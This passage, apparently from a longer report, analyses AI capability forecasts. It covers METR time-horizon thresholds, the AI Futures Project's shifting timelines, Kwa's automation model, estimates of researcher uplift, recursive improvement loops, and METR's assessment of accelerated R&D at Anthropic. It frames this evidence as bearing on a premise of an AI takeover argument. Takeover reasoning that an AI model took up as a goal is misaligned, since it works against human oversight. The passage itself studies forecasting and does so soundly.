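The 80% threshold is a rough choice. Lifland reasoned that an AI system as evenly skilled as a team of good engineers would need a success rate somewhat below 50%, because even good engineers often take longer than the recorded time. But AI skills are more uneven than human skills, so a company would still need people for the tasks its agents could not do. He settled on 80%, partly because METR reports that figure.

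The AI Futures Project later replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a milestone that doesn't require 30-fold speed. It is reached when the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut his median estimate of the horizon required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6's horizon was already on METR's chart, so he was changing his view of how capable an AI with a given horizon is.

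| Who proposed it | Horizon | Success rate | Kind of task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | more than 20 hours | 50% | benchmark | minimum for a tenfold speed-up |
| Interviewed researcher | 40 hours | not stated | benchmark | milestone to watch |
| OpenAI | a few days | not stated | well-defined research | research intern |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 80% | benchmark | superhuman coder |
| Lifland | 6 months | 80% | real work | superhuman coder |
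| Lifland | 10 years | 80% | benchmark | superhuman coder |
| Kokotajlo | 3 years, then 1 year | 80% | benchmark | automated coder |

### Why days may not be enough

Lifland's larger figure, ten years, is longer than almost any engineer spends on one task. He reached it by multiplying six months of real work by 20, mainly because benchmark tasks come with clear goals and quick feedback. Another reason was that METR's participants were not the best people available, were not always specialists, and knew little about the code. Some of METR's scoring is stricter than a real employer would be, which was a reason to use a smaller multiplier.

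Lifland's factor of 20, proposed a year and a half before the companies published their data, is roughly in line with the 33-fold gap that Naam later found at OpenAI. If the 33-fold ratio is right and holds for longer tasks, a ten-year benchmark horizon corresponds to about 600 hours of real work, or a little under four months.

Six months is still much longer than most tasks researchers give to agents. The threshold is that long because large projects depend on knowledge that people build up as they work. Four months into a project, an engineer remembers why the team abandoned a design in the second month and which early results nobody trusts. Anyone who divides the project into one-day tasks has to remember these things and include them in the instructions. An agent with a one-day horizon might therefore do every task well and still need a human to keep track of the project as a whole.

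However, the same point suggests that a factor of 20 is too large for long tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs two weeks to learn a codebase. That makes the newcomer many times slower than an insider on a one-day job, but it adds only about 8% to a six-month project. Lifland acknowledged that familiarity matters less on longer tasks. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers used short jobs, so forecasters shouldn't apply its ratio to months-long projects.

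### Measuring the other gaps separately

A forecaster can estimate each difficulty separately instead of including them all in one very long horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic do this in their second method, which Lifland trusted more than the first. The method starts from the point when AI saturates RE-Bench, which they defined as an average score of 1.5 on five of its seven problems, better than about 95% of the human attempts. They expected AI to reach that score in 2026, and guessed that the agent that did so would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours.

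They then listed the gaps that would remain between the agent and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each one. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, contributed its own estimates. The table gives the medians.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
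| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

(The sum of the medians is only a rough guide to the median total, because the ranges are wide and lopsided.)

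Task length makes up 42% of Lifland's sum, 49% of Jurkovic's and 17% of FutureSearch's. All three therefore thought an agent with a month-long horizon on tidy tasks would have covered less than half the distance. The largest disagreement is over vague goals and missing feedback, where FutureSearch's estimate is six times Jurkovic's.

Jurkovic had some data on this gap. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of METR's messier tasks of under an hour. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on the tidier tasks of that length 15 months earlier, in November 2023. On tasks of more than an hour, the lag was seven months. He lowered his estimate to three months because he expected that an agent able to do long projects would already have closed much of the gap. Lifland also found this plausible, but admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him without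 having as much practical effect as he expected.

METR's latest results give some support to the longer estimates. Models with reported horizons of about a working week were at best close to the standard when they designed evaluations, so they were not yet as good at open-ended tasks as at long, checkable ones. But a working week is only a quarter of the month-long horizon in the forecast, and the gap between the two kinds of task could narrow before models reach that horizon.

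The second method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After they allowed for factors outside both methods, their overall medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033. The 80% intervals all began in 2026 or 2027, and Jurkovic's, the narrowest, extended to 2040.

### Extrapolating from 40 hours

The effect of the threshold on the date depends on how fast horizons grow. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a reported horizon of about 40 hours. Naam cites a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capabilities index and got 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. With the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the time needed to reach a horizon of H hours is:

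months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 40)

For a work-month of 167 hours, H / 40 is about 4.2, which takes 2.1 doublings, or seven months, to reach. The table also gives the times if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
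| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 22 months | 49 months |

At a constant pace, the horizon would reach one work-month in about April 2027, one work-year in mid-2028 and ten work-years in mid-2029. If that pace held, two people with thresholds of 40 hours and 20,000 hours, a 500-fold difference, would disagree about the date by less than three years.

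The forecasts for *AI 2027* show the same effect. The horizon Lifland required on the benchmark was about 80 times Jurkovic's, but their first method, which extrapolated the time horizon, gave both a median of 2027. The following month, Lifland moved his median to February 2029 without changing the required horizon. The largest correction, of 13 months, came from better modeling of the diminishing returns to research effort.

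Requiring greater reliability also adds less time than one might expect. The forecasters' thresholds are for 80% success, while the 40 hours is presumably a 50% horizon. Lifland assumed that a 50% horizon is about five times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2.3 doublings, or eight months. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly 11, which would make the gap about a year.

The doubling time makes a much bigger difference. The same nine doublings would take about five years at the 207 days METR originally calculated, and 14 years at 19 months, the slowest reading of OpenAI's data on its own tasks.

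In April, for example, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At the new pace, the shorter horizon saves about six months. The faster doubling saves about 16 months, because a work-year is about 11 doublings from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of a little over an hour, and each doubling takes a month and a half less. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

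### Why horizons might become infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that horizons would grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the original version of their model, each takes 10% less. If the first takes 3.6 months, the second takes 3.24 and the third 2.92. The total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

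The horizon would then become infinite in three years, meaning that the agent's success rate would not fall to 50% at any task length. This would happen, for example, if an agent became so good at noticing and repairing its mistakes that it succeeded at 60% of tasks however long they were.

One argument for faster doublings is that the skills needed for long tasks may carry over to still longer ones. For people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than from one-day to two-day projects, because someone who can manage a month of work already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from errors. Lifland and Jurkovic also saw some evidence of faster doublings in METR's data, where horizons had doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period.

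They recognised that this evidence was weak because it came from only a few models. A single change, such as the growth of reinforcement learning, could also move horizons onto a faster exponential trend, and during the first few doublings nobody could distinguish this from superexponential growth.

Superhuman AI would also not necessarily have an infinite horizon. METR measures how often an agent succeeds, not whether a person would have done better. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI system could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer. Lifland and Jurkovic made this point themselves, although they still thought that horizons might become extremely long.

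The rate at which the doubling time shrinks is also a guess. The horizon becomes infinite after 72 months instead of 36 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and after 24 months if each takes 15% less. The time to reach a horizon of ten work-years varies much less, from 27 months at 5% to 18 months at 15%.

These calculations assume that nothing else slows progress. In the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project introduced around the end of 2025, a model's horizon depends on the computing power and research behind it. In a reply to a reader, the group pointed out that its projected growth in computing power and human labour slows over time. If the last few doublings come after that slowdown, each could take years, and a high threshold would delay the milestone far more than the table shows.

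### Kwa's objection

Thomas Kwa, first author of the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, thinks forecasters should not use them in this way. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he objects to one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing it could move the model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is "too poorly defined to nail down this parameter", and that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range much more.

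His own model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. Its main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × ln(E / E₅₀)))

E is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in no time and people do the rest, researchers work 1 / (1 − f) times as fast as before. Automating half of the tasks gives a twofold uplift, and automating 90% gives the tenfold uplift that METR uses as its warning level.

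A second equation describes how fast the software efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour and C is computing power. Dividing L by (1 − f) represents people concentrating on the tasks that AI can't do, so automation speeds up research. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing contribute, and a larger β means improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

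Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. If it started in the middle of that range and v had a middle value, reaching 99% would require about two million times as much effective compute. He assumed that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take a little under six years. This rough calculation gives late 2031, close to the 2032 of his full simulation.

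The model therefore has no threshold horizon, but it still depends on v, which is uncertain. Varying v alone across Kwa's range changes the six years to anything from three to more than eight. One way he suggests to estimate v is to combine time horizons with a guess at the lengths of real tasks, perhaps correcting for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Horizons would then help show how automation increases, and nobody would have to pick a length at which it is complete. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, and spent about 15 hours on the model and its write-up.

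### From horizons to uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved towards Kwa's position. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They still used time horizons and AI companies' revenue as inputs, but gave the most weight to a third, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

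The simplest version of their method assumes that the gain from AI, defined as uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives around May 2028. The threshold matters little here too. It would take 16 months to reach 10x and 25 months to reach 32x, the median from the full model.

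The current uplift matters more. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study had found uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x and METR believed these were too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 1.04x puts the automated coder 44 months away, and 4x puts it 13 months away. That 31-month difference is almost the same as the difference between 40 hours and ten work-years on the horizon trend.

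On the numbers alone, uplift isn't obviously a better input than time horizon, but researchers can reduce the uncertainty by measuring current uplift more carefully, for example with randomised trials. By contrast, no experiment today can show whether a company needs a time horizon of a month or of ten years.

Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that his estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for each method, and the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

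The group also compares events with its original scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. At the higher rate, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

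Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as that finding implied.

Most of the simple methods in the November update extend trends in research taste, in the uplift that staff report, in Anthropic's figures for automated work, or in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none extrapolates a time horizon. They give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their full model that matched the acceleration they had inferred from METR's report, the median was February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

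These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had pushed their forecast for autonomous coding back to the early 2030s. Horizons kept growing quickly throughout, so most of the later changes came from new judgements about the pace of growth, what a given horizon implies, and evidence from inside Anthropic. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months earlier.

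### What AI researchers watch

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed watch several things besides task length. Milestones came up in 22 of the 25 interviews, and coding ability was the most common, with eight mentions. One professor's example was a system that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. The largest change in Lifland and Jurkovic's month-long projects is also 10,000 lines. Five researchers mentioned existence proofs, such as an AI system that discovers a new algorithm or trains a model by itself, even if it can't do so reliably. Three mentioned uplift, and one of them would look for a tenfold gain, the same level as METR's.

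Fifteen of the researchers distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many. Another suggested watching whether a model can rank its own answers, because once it can, human checking would no longer limit progress. It isn't obvious how to measure any of these abilities as a task length in hours.

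The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. The interviews also predate the models that reached 40 hours.

A forecasting researcher in the study said that with any threshold, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to mark. A 40-hour horizon is fairly concrete, and models have reportedly reached it while people still run the laboratories. Other participants proposed waiting until companies no longer need researchers. That is much closer to what people worry about, but it would give no advance warning.

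## From automated research work to faster AI progress

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November because of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and time horizons played little part in the change. This kind of evidence bears on the fourth premise of the takeover argument, which is that AI speeds up AI progress by doing research, and that the gains feed back into further research.

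Automated research work leads to faster AI progress in two steps. The work must first raise researchers' total output (researcher uplift), and the higher output must then make models improve faster (acceleration of AI progress). Some of the gain is lost at each step, so a company's AI can write most of its code while its models improve only a little faster than before.

### What eight times as much code is worth

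Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa worked out what this implies for researcher uplift, in a note that gives his own opinion and with which some of his METR colleagues disagree. He started from the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists commonly use for output that needs more than one input:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

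Y is a researcher's output, N is the amount of code the researcher produces, O is the amount of everything else they produce, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by M and changes nothing else, output grows by a factor of M^β. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he kept it fixed throughout. The uplift depends heavily on this value. It would be 1.7x if coding took a quarter of the time and 4.3x if coding took 70%, and it would exceed 2x only if coding took more than a third.

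Cobb-Douglas also assumes a fixed degree to which code can substitute for other work. If the two are needed together, like left and right shoes, extra code is nearly useless without more of the other work. If they are nearly interchangeable, like butter and margarine, extra code is almost as useful as more of the other work. A more general formula, called CES, has a parameter σ that measures how easily one can replace the other. It is zero for the shoes, one for Cobb-Douglas, and higher for closer substitutes.

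One might expect σ to change the answer a great deal, but it hardly does, because the eightfold increase already limits what σ can be. If code and other work are complements, researchers use the time they save on coding for other things. Total code then rises eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive. If they are substitutes, researchers move into coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Kwa's calculations for several values of σ show how these effects offset each other:

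| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Kwa rejects the top row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. With σ at zero, an eightfold increase in code is impossible, because code would grow only in proportion to other work, and moving all coding time to other work would at most double both. A common objection to premise 4 is that the tasks AI can't do will cap the gains from the tasks it can. By mid-2026, the work that remained with people had not capped gains as strictly as a σ of zero would, provided the extra code was worth writing.

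AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than work on high-stakes code. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and his central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x. If AI also made everything besides coding 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate of 2.83x would rise to 3.22x.

### Why lines of code and self-reports mislead

These estimates assume a line of code represents as much work now as it did before, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, gives a 4.4-fold increase and lowers the estimated uplift to about 2x.

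Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code explains much more than this. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5, so most of the later growth must have a cause other than wordiness.

The cause might be code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done either by hand. People may also write more code because coding with AI is fun. The formulas don't account for this, since they assume that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

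A randomised trial times whole tasks, which avoids the problem of counting lines of code. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20%, though the developers believed the tools had sped them up by about 20%. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial no longer gives a reliable answer. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it had no good way to time people who ran several agents at once.

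The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR expects speedups to overstate gains in value in general, presumably because people use AI for many tasks that wouldn't be worth doing without it. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period, though in different people.

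Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. They reported an average of 4x in April and, for the company's best internal model, about 12x in October. The Indian Express says the October figure is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That figure comes largely from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

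Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the April figure were right, Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood thought that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, from around the same time, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

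The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the reported 12x for an error of that size would still leave 8x. But Anthropic's staff could easily have made a larger error, because they had to imagine working without tools they now use all day, while METR's developers were judging tasks they had just done.

### From faster researchers to faster research

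Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. A team that writes its experiments three times as fast won't learn three times as much if the experiments then wait for chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests this rule for the combined effect:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83x, Kwa's basic estimate, makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5x. This difference between uplift and speed may be why Anthropic wrote in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, although Kwa's method gives an uplift above 2x for about the same time. Kwa thinks the two estimates probably measure different things.

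The exponents are judgement calls, and the form of the rule matters as much as their values. Under this rule, extra labour always helps, though with diminishing returns, so a tenfold uplift would make research about 3.5 times as fast. If research needed experiments and ideas in closer to fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the number of experiments the company could afford would soon limit progress. Agents with good research judgement could loosen that limit by picking experiments that are more likely to teach something, but judgement is the part of research they are worst at.

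Labour also has bottlenecks. In Kwa's forecasting model, the tasks left to people determine the pace, so going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the uplift. The remaining tasks will tend to be the ones agents do worst, such as writing serving code at OpenAI, and the average success rate could rise while agents barely improve at some of the work.

Computing power also grows without help from AI. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies annual research input by 1.6. A laboratory that buys chips quickly enough could therefore speed up even if its agents contributed nothing, so it is hard to say how much of an acceleration is due to AI.

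### When the feedback sustains itself

Whether progress keeps accelerating once AI contributes to research depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth express this as r, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. If AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating when r is greater than 1.

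Suppose that something outside the loop doubles research effort once. Software quality then doubles r times. That gives the AI researchers r further doublings of effective effort, which produce r² more doublings of software, and so on. The total is:

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

With r at 0.5, the total is one doubling of software, half from the original push and half from the feedback. With r at 0.8, the total is four doublings, after which progress returns to its old pace. With r at 1.2, each round is larger than the one before (1.2 doublings, then 1.44, then 1.73), and the process continues until something else stops it. A loop with r below 1 can still multiply progress several times over. During the first few rounds, an r of 0.8 would be very hard to distinguish from an r of 1.2.

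A fixed stock of chips makes the condition harder to meet. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling labour alone multiplies research input by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is 0.55 of a doubling. For the loop to run on labour alone, r for all inputs together would then have to exceed 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. The required r is much lower if experiments need little computing power.

The calculation also assumes that AI does all of the research. While people still do some of it, doubling software quality less than doubles research effort, so the loop is weaker than r suggests. The loop gets stronger as people hand over more work, even if r stays the same. This helps reconcile the published estimates. Davidson and Eth's conclusion that r could plausibly exceed 1 is about fully automated research, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, found the loops too weak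 at present. Naam's view is harder to reconcile, because more automation could make the loop five to ten times stronger only if AI now contributes a small part of research effort.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

These calculations all start from guesses about how research works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead started by measuring how fast one company's models were improving, and then investigated the causes.

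According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. According to the passages Zvi quotes from the report, the information available to the team included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

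METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index rises in roughly a straight line when progress is steady, so a change in slope indicates a change in pace. Since October 2025, the slope has been 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

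The newest models strongly affect the result. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher one because it added models that Anthropic had not yet released, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models make that reading much less plausible.

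The statistical interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and at 1.1x there is almost nothing to explain. The benchmarks in the index also have checkable answers, and the strongest models score near the maximum on a growing number of them.

The result goes against what METR's own team expected, which counts in its favour. Diminishing returns should slow a laboratory down, so a visible acceleration requires something else to grow unusually fast. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

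Readers can check very little of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

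METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. It reported that Anthropic, halfway through the process, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's public statements had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to look fast. Its August risk report said that the speedup was significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found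 it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

### One company or the whole field

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists this among the report's main limitations but still finds its central result significant. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

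If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. A company that really was behind and caught up would show the same pattern. Suppose every company used to gain 10 points a year and the frontier now gains 14. A company that began the year 5 points behind the others and ended it level with them would have gained 19 points, 1.9 times the old rate, although the frontier had sped up only 1.4-fold. METR says an unusually slow early rate at Anthropic is one reason its estimate may be too high.

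If the difference comes from tuning, Anthropic's scores may be the better guide. Competitors that trained towards the benchmarks early would have had inflated scores before October 2025 and less room to rise afterwards, so including their scores would hide part of a real acceleration. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further change after October 2025. But a new training technique of similar importance could cause another one-time increase in the slope without AI speeding up research.

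### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls the figure very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Most of the reasoning behind the guess is redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tests whether the claim is believable by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. She works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report. Models improve through better software and more training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. She estimates a software speed-up of 2.5x to 3x, and widens this to 2x to 3x because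 the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as she assumes, the required uplift is the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x.

The same calculation works for other readings of METR's results. If software supplied a share s of progress before the acceleration, an overall acceleration of A requires a software speed-up of 1 + (A − 1) / s. The table's ranges use shares of two thirds and one half, and its last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour.

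| Acceleration caused by AI | Software speed-up needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.6x to 1.8x | 2.4x to 2.9x |
| 1.72x (80% of Anthropic's extra speed) | 2.1x to 2.4x | 3.8x to 5.1x |
| 1.9x (all of Anthropic's extra speed) | 2.4x to 2.8x | 4.7x to 6.5x |

The first row shows that an acceleration of 1.4x requires about as much uplift from AI as Kwa derived from Anthropic's code. The figures for Anthropic alone imply more uplift, in some cases at least twice as much. That isn't absurd, since Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter and the company's models have improved since then.

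Cotra thinks that the true uplift must be higher still, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to hold the new pace. She estimates an uplift of perhaps 10x, which she notes is close to the 12x in the staff polls. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR gave the polls almost no weight and her own figure comes from round assumptions. Even so, diminishing returns mean that if Anthropic is to stay at twice its old pace for another year with no unusual growth in computing power or staff, AI's contribution will have to rise considerably.

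Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that computing power stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Once AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives a company a strong incentive to buy more compute. When Tadepalli counts this expansion separately, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

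Greenblatt's rule shows roughly why. If AI multiplies labour by U and the company expands its experiment compute by the same factor beyond the earlier trend, research speeds up by U^0.55 × U^0.45, which equals U. Labour accounts for 55% of that speedup (in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The required uplift also drops sharply, to only 2.4x to 2.8x for software that progresses 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast, which is again within the range that Kwa got from the code. With enough extra chips, METR's full 1.9x would therefore be compatible with quite moderate help from AI.

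Whether AI "caused" the part that came from computing power depends partly on definition, since the company might not have bought the chips without AI. The distinction matters because a loop that runs through software alone could continue on the chips a company already has, while one that also runs through purchases slows down when the money or the supply of chips does. Tadepalli concludes from this that limits on research computing would be more effective than one would expect from METR's 80%.

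METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One change of slope is not enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound, and only a further steepening over the coming months would be evidence that it will.

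### Acceleration at horizons of hours and days

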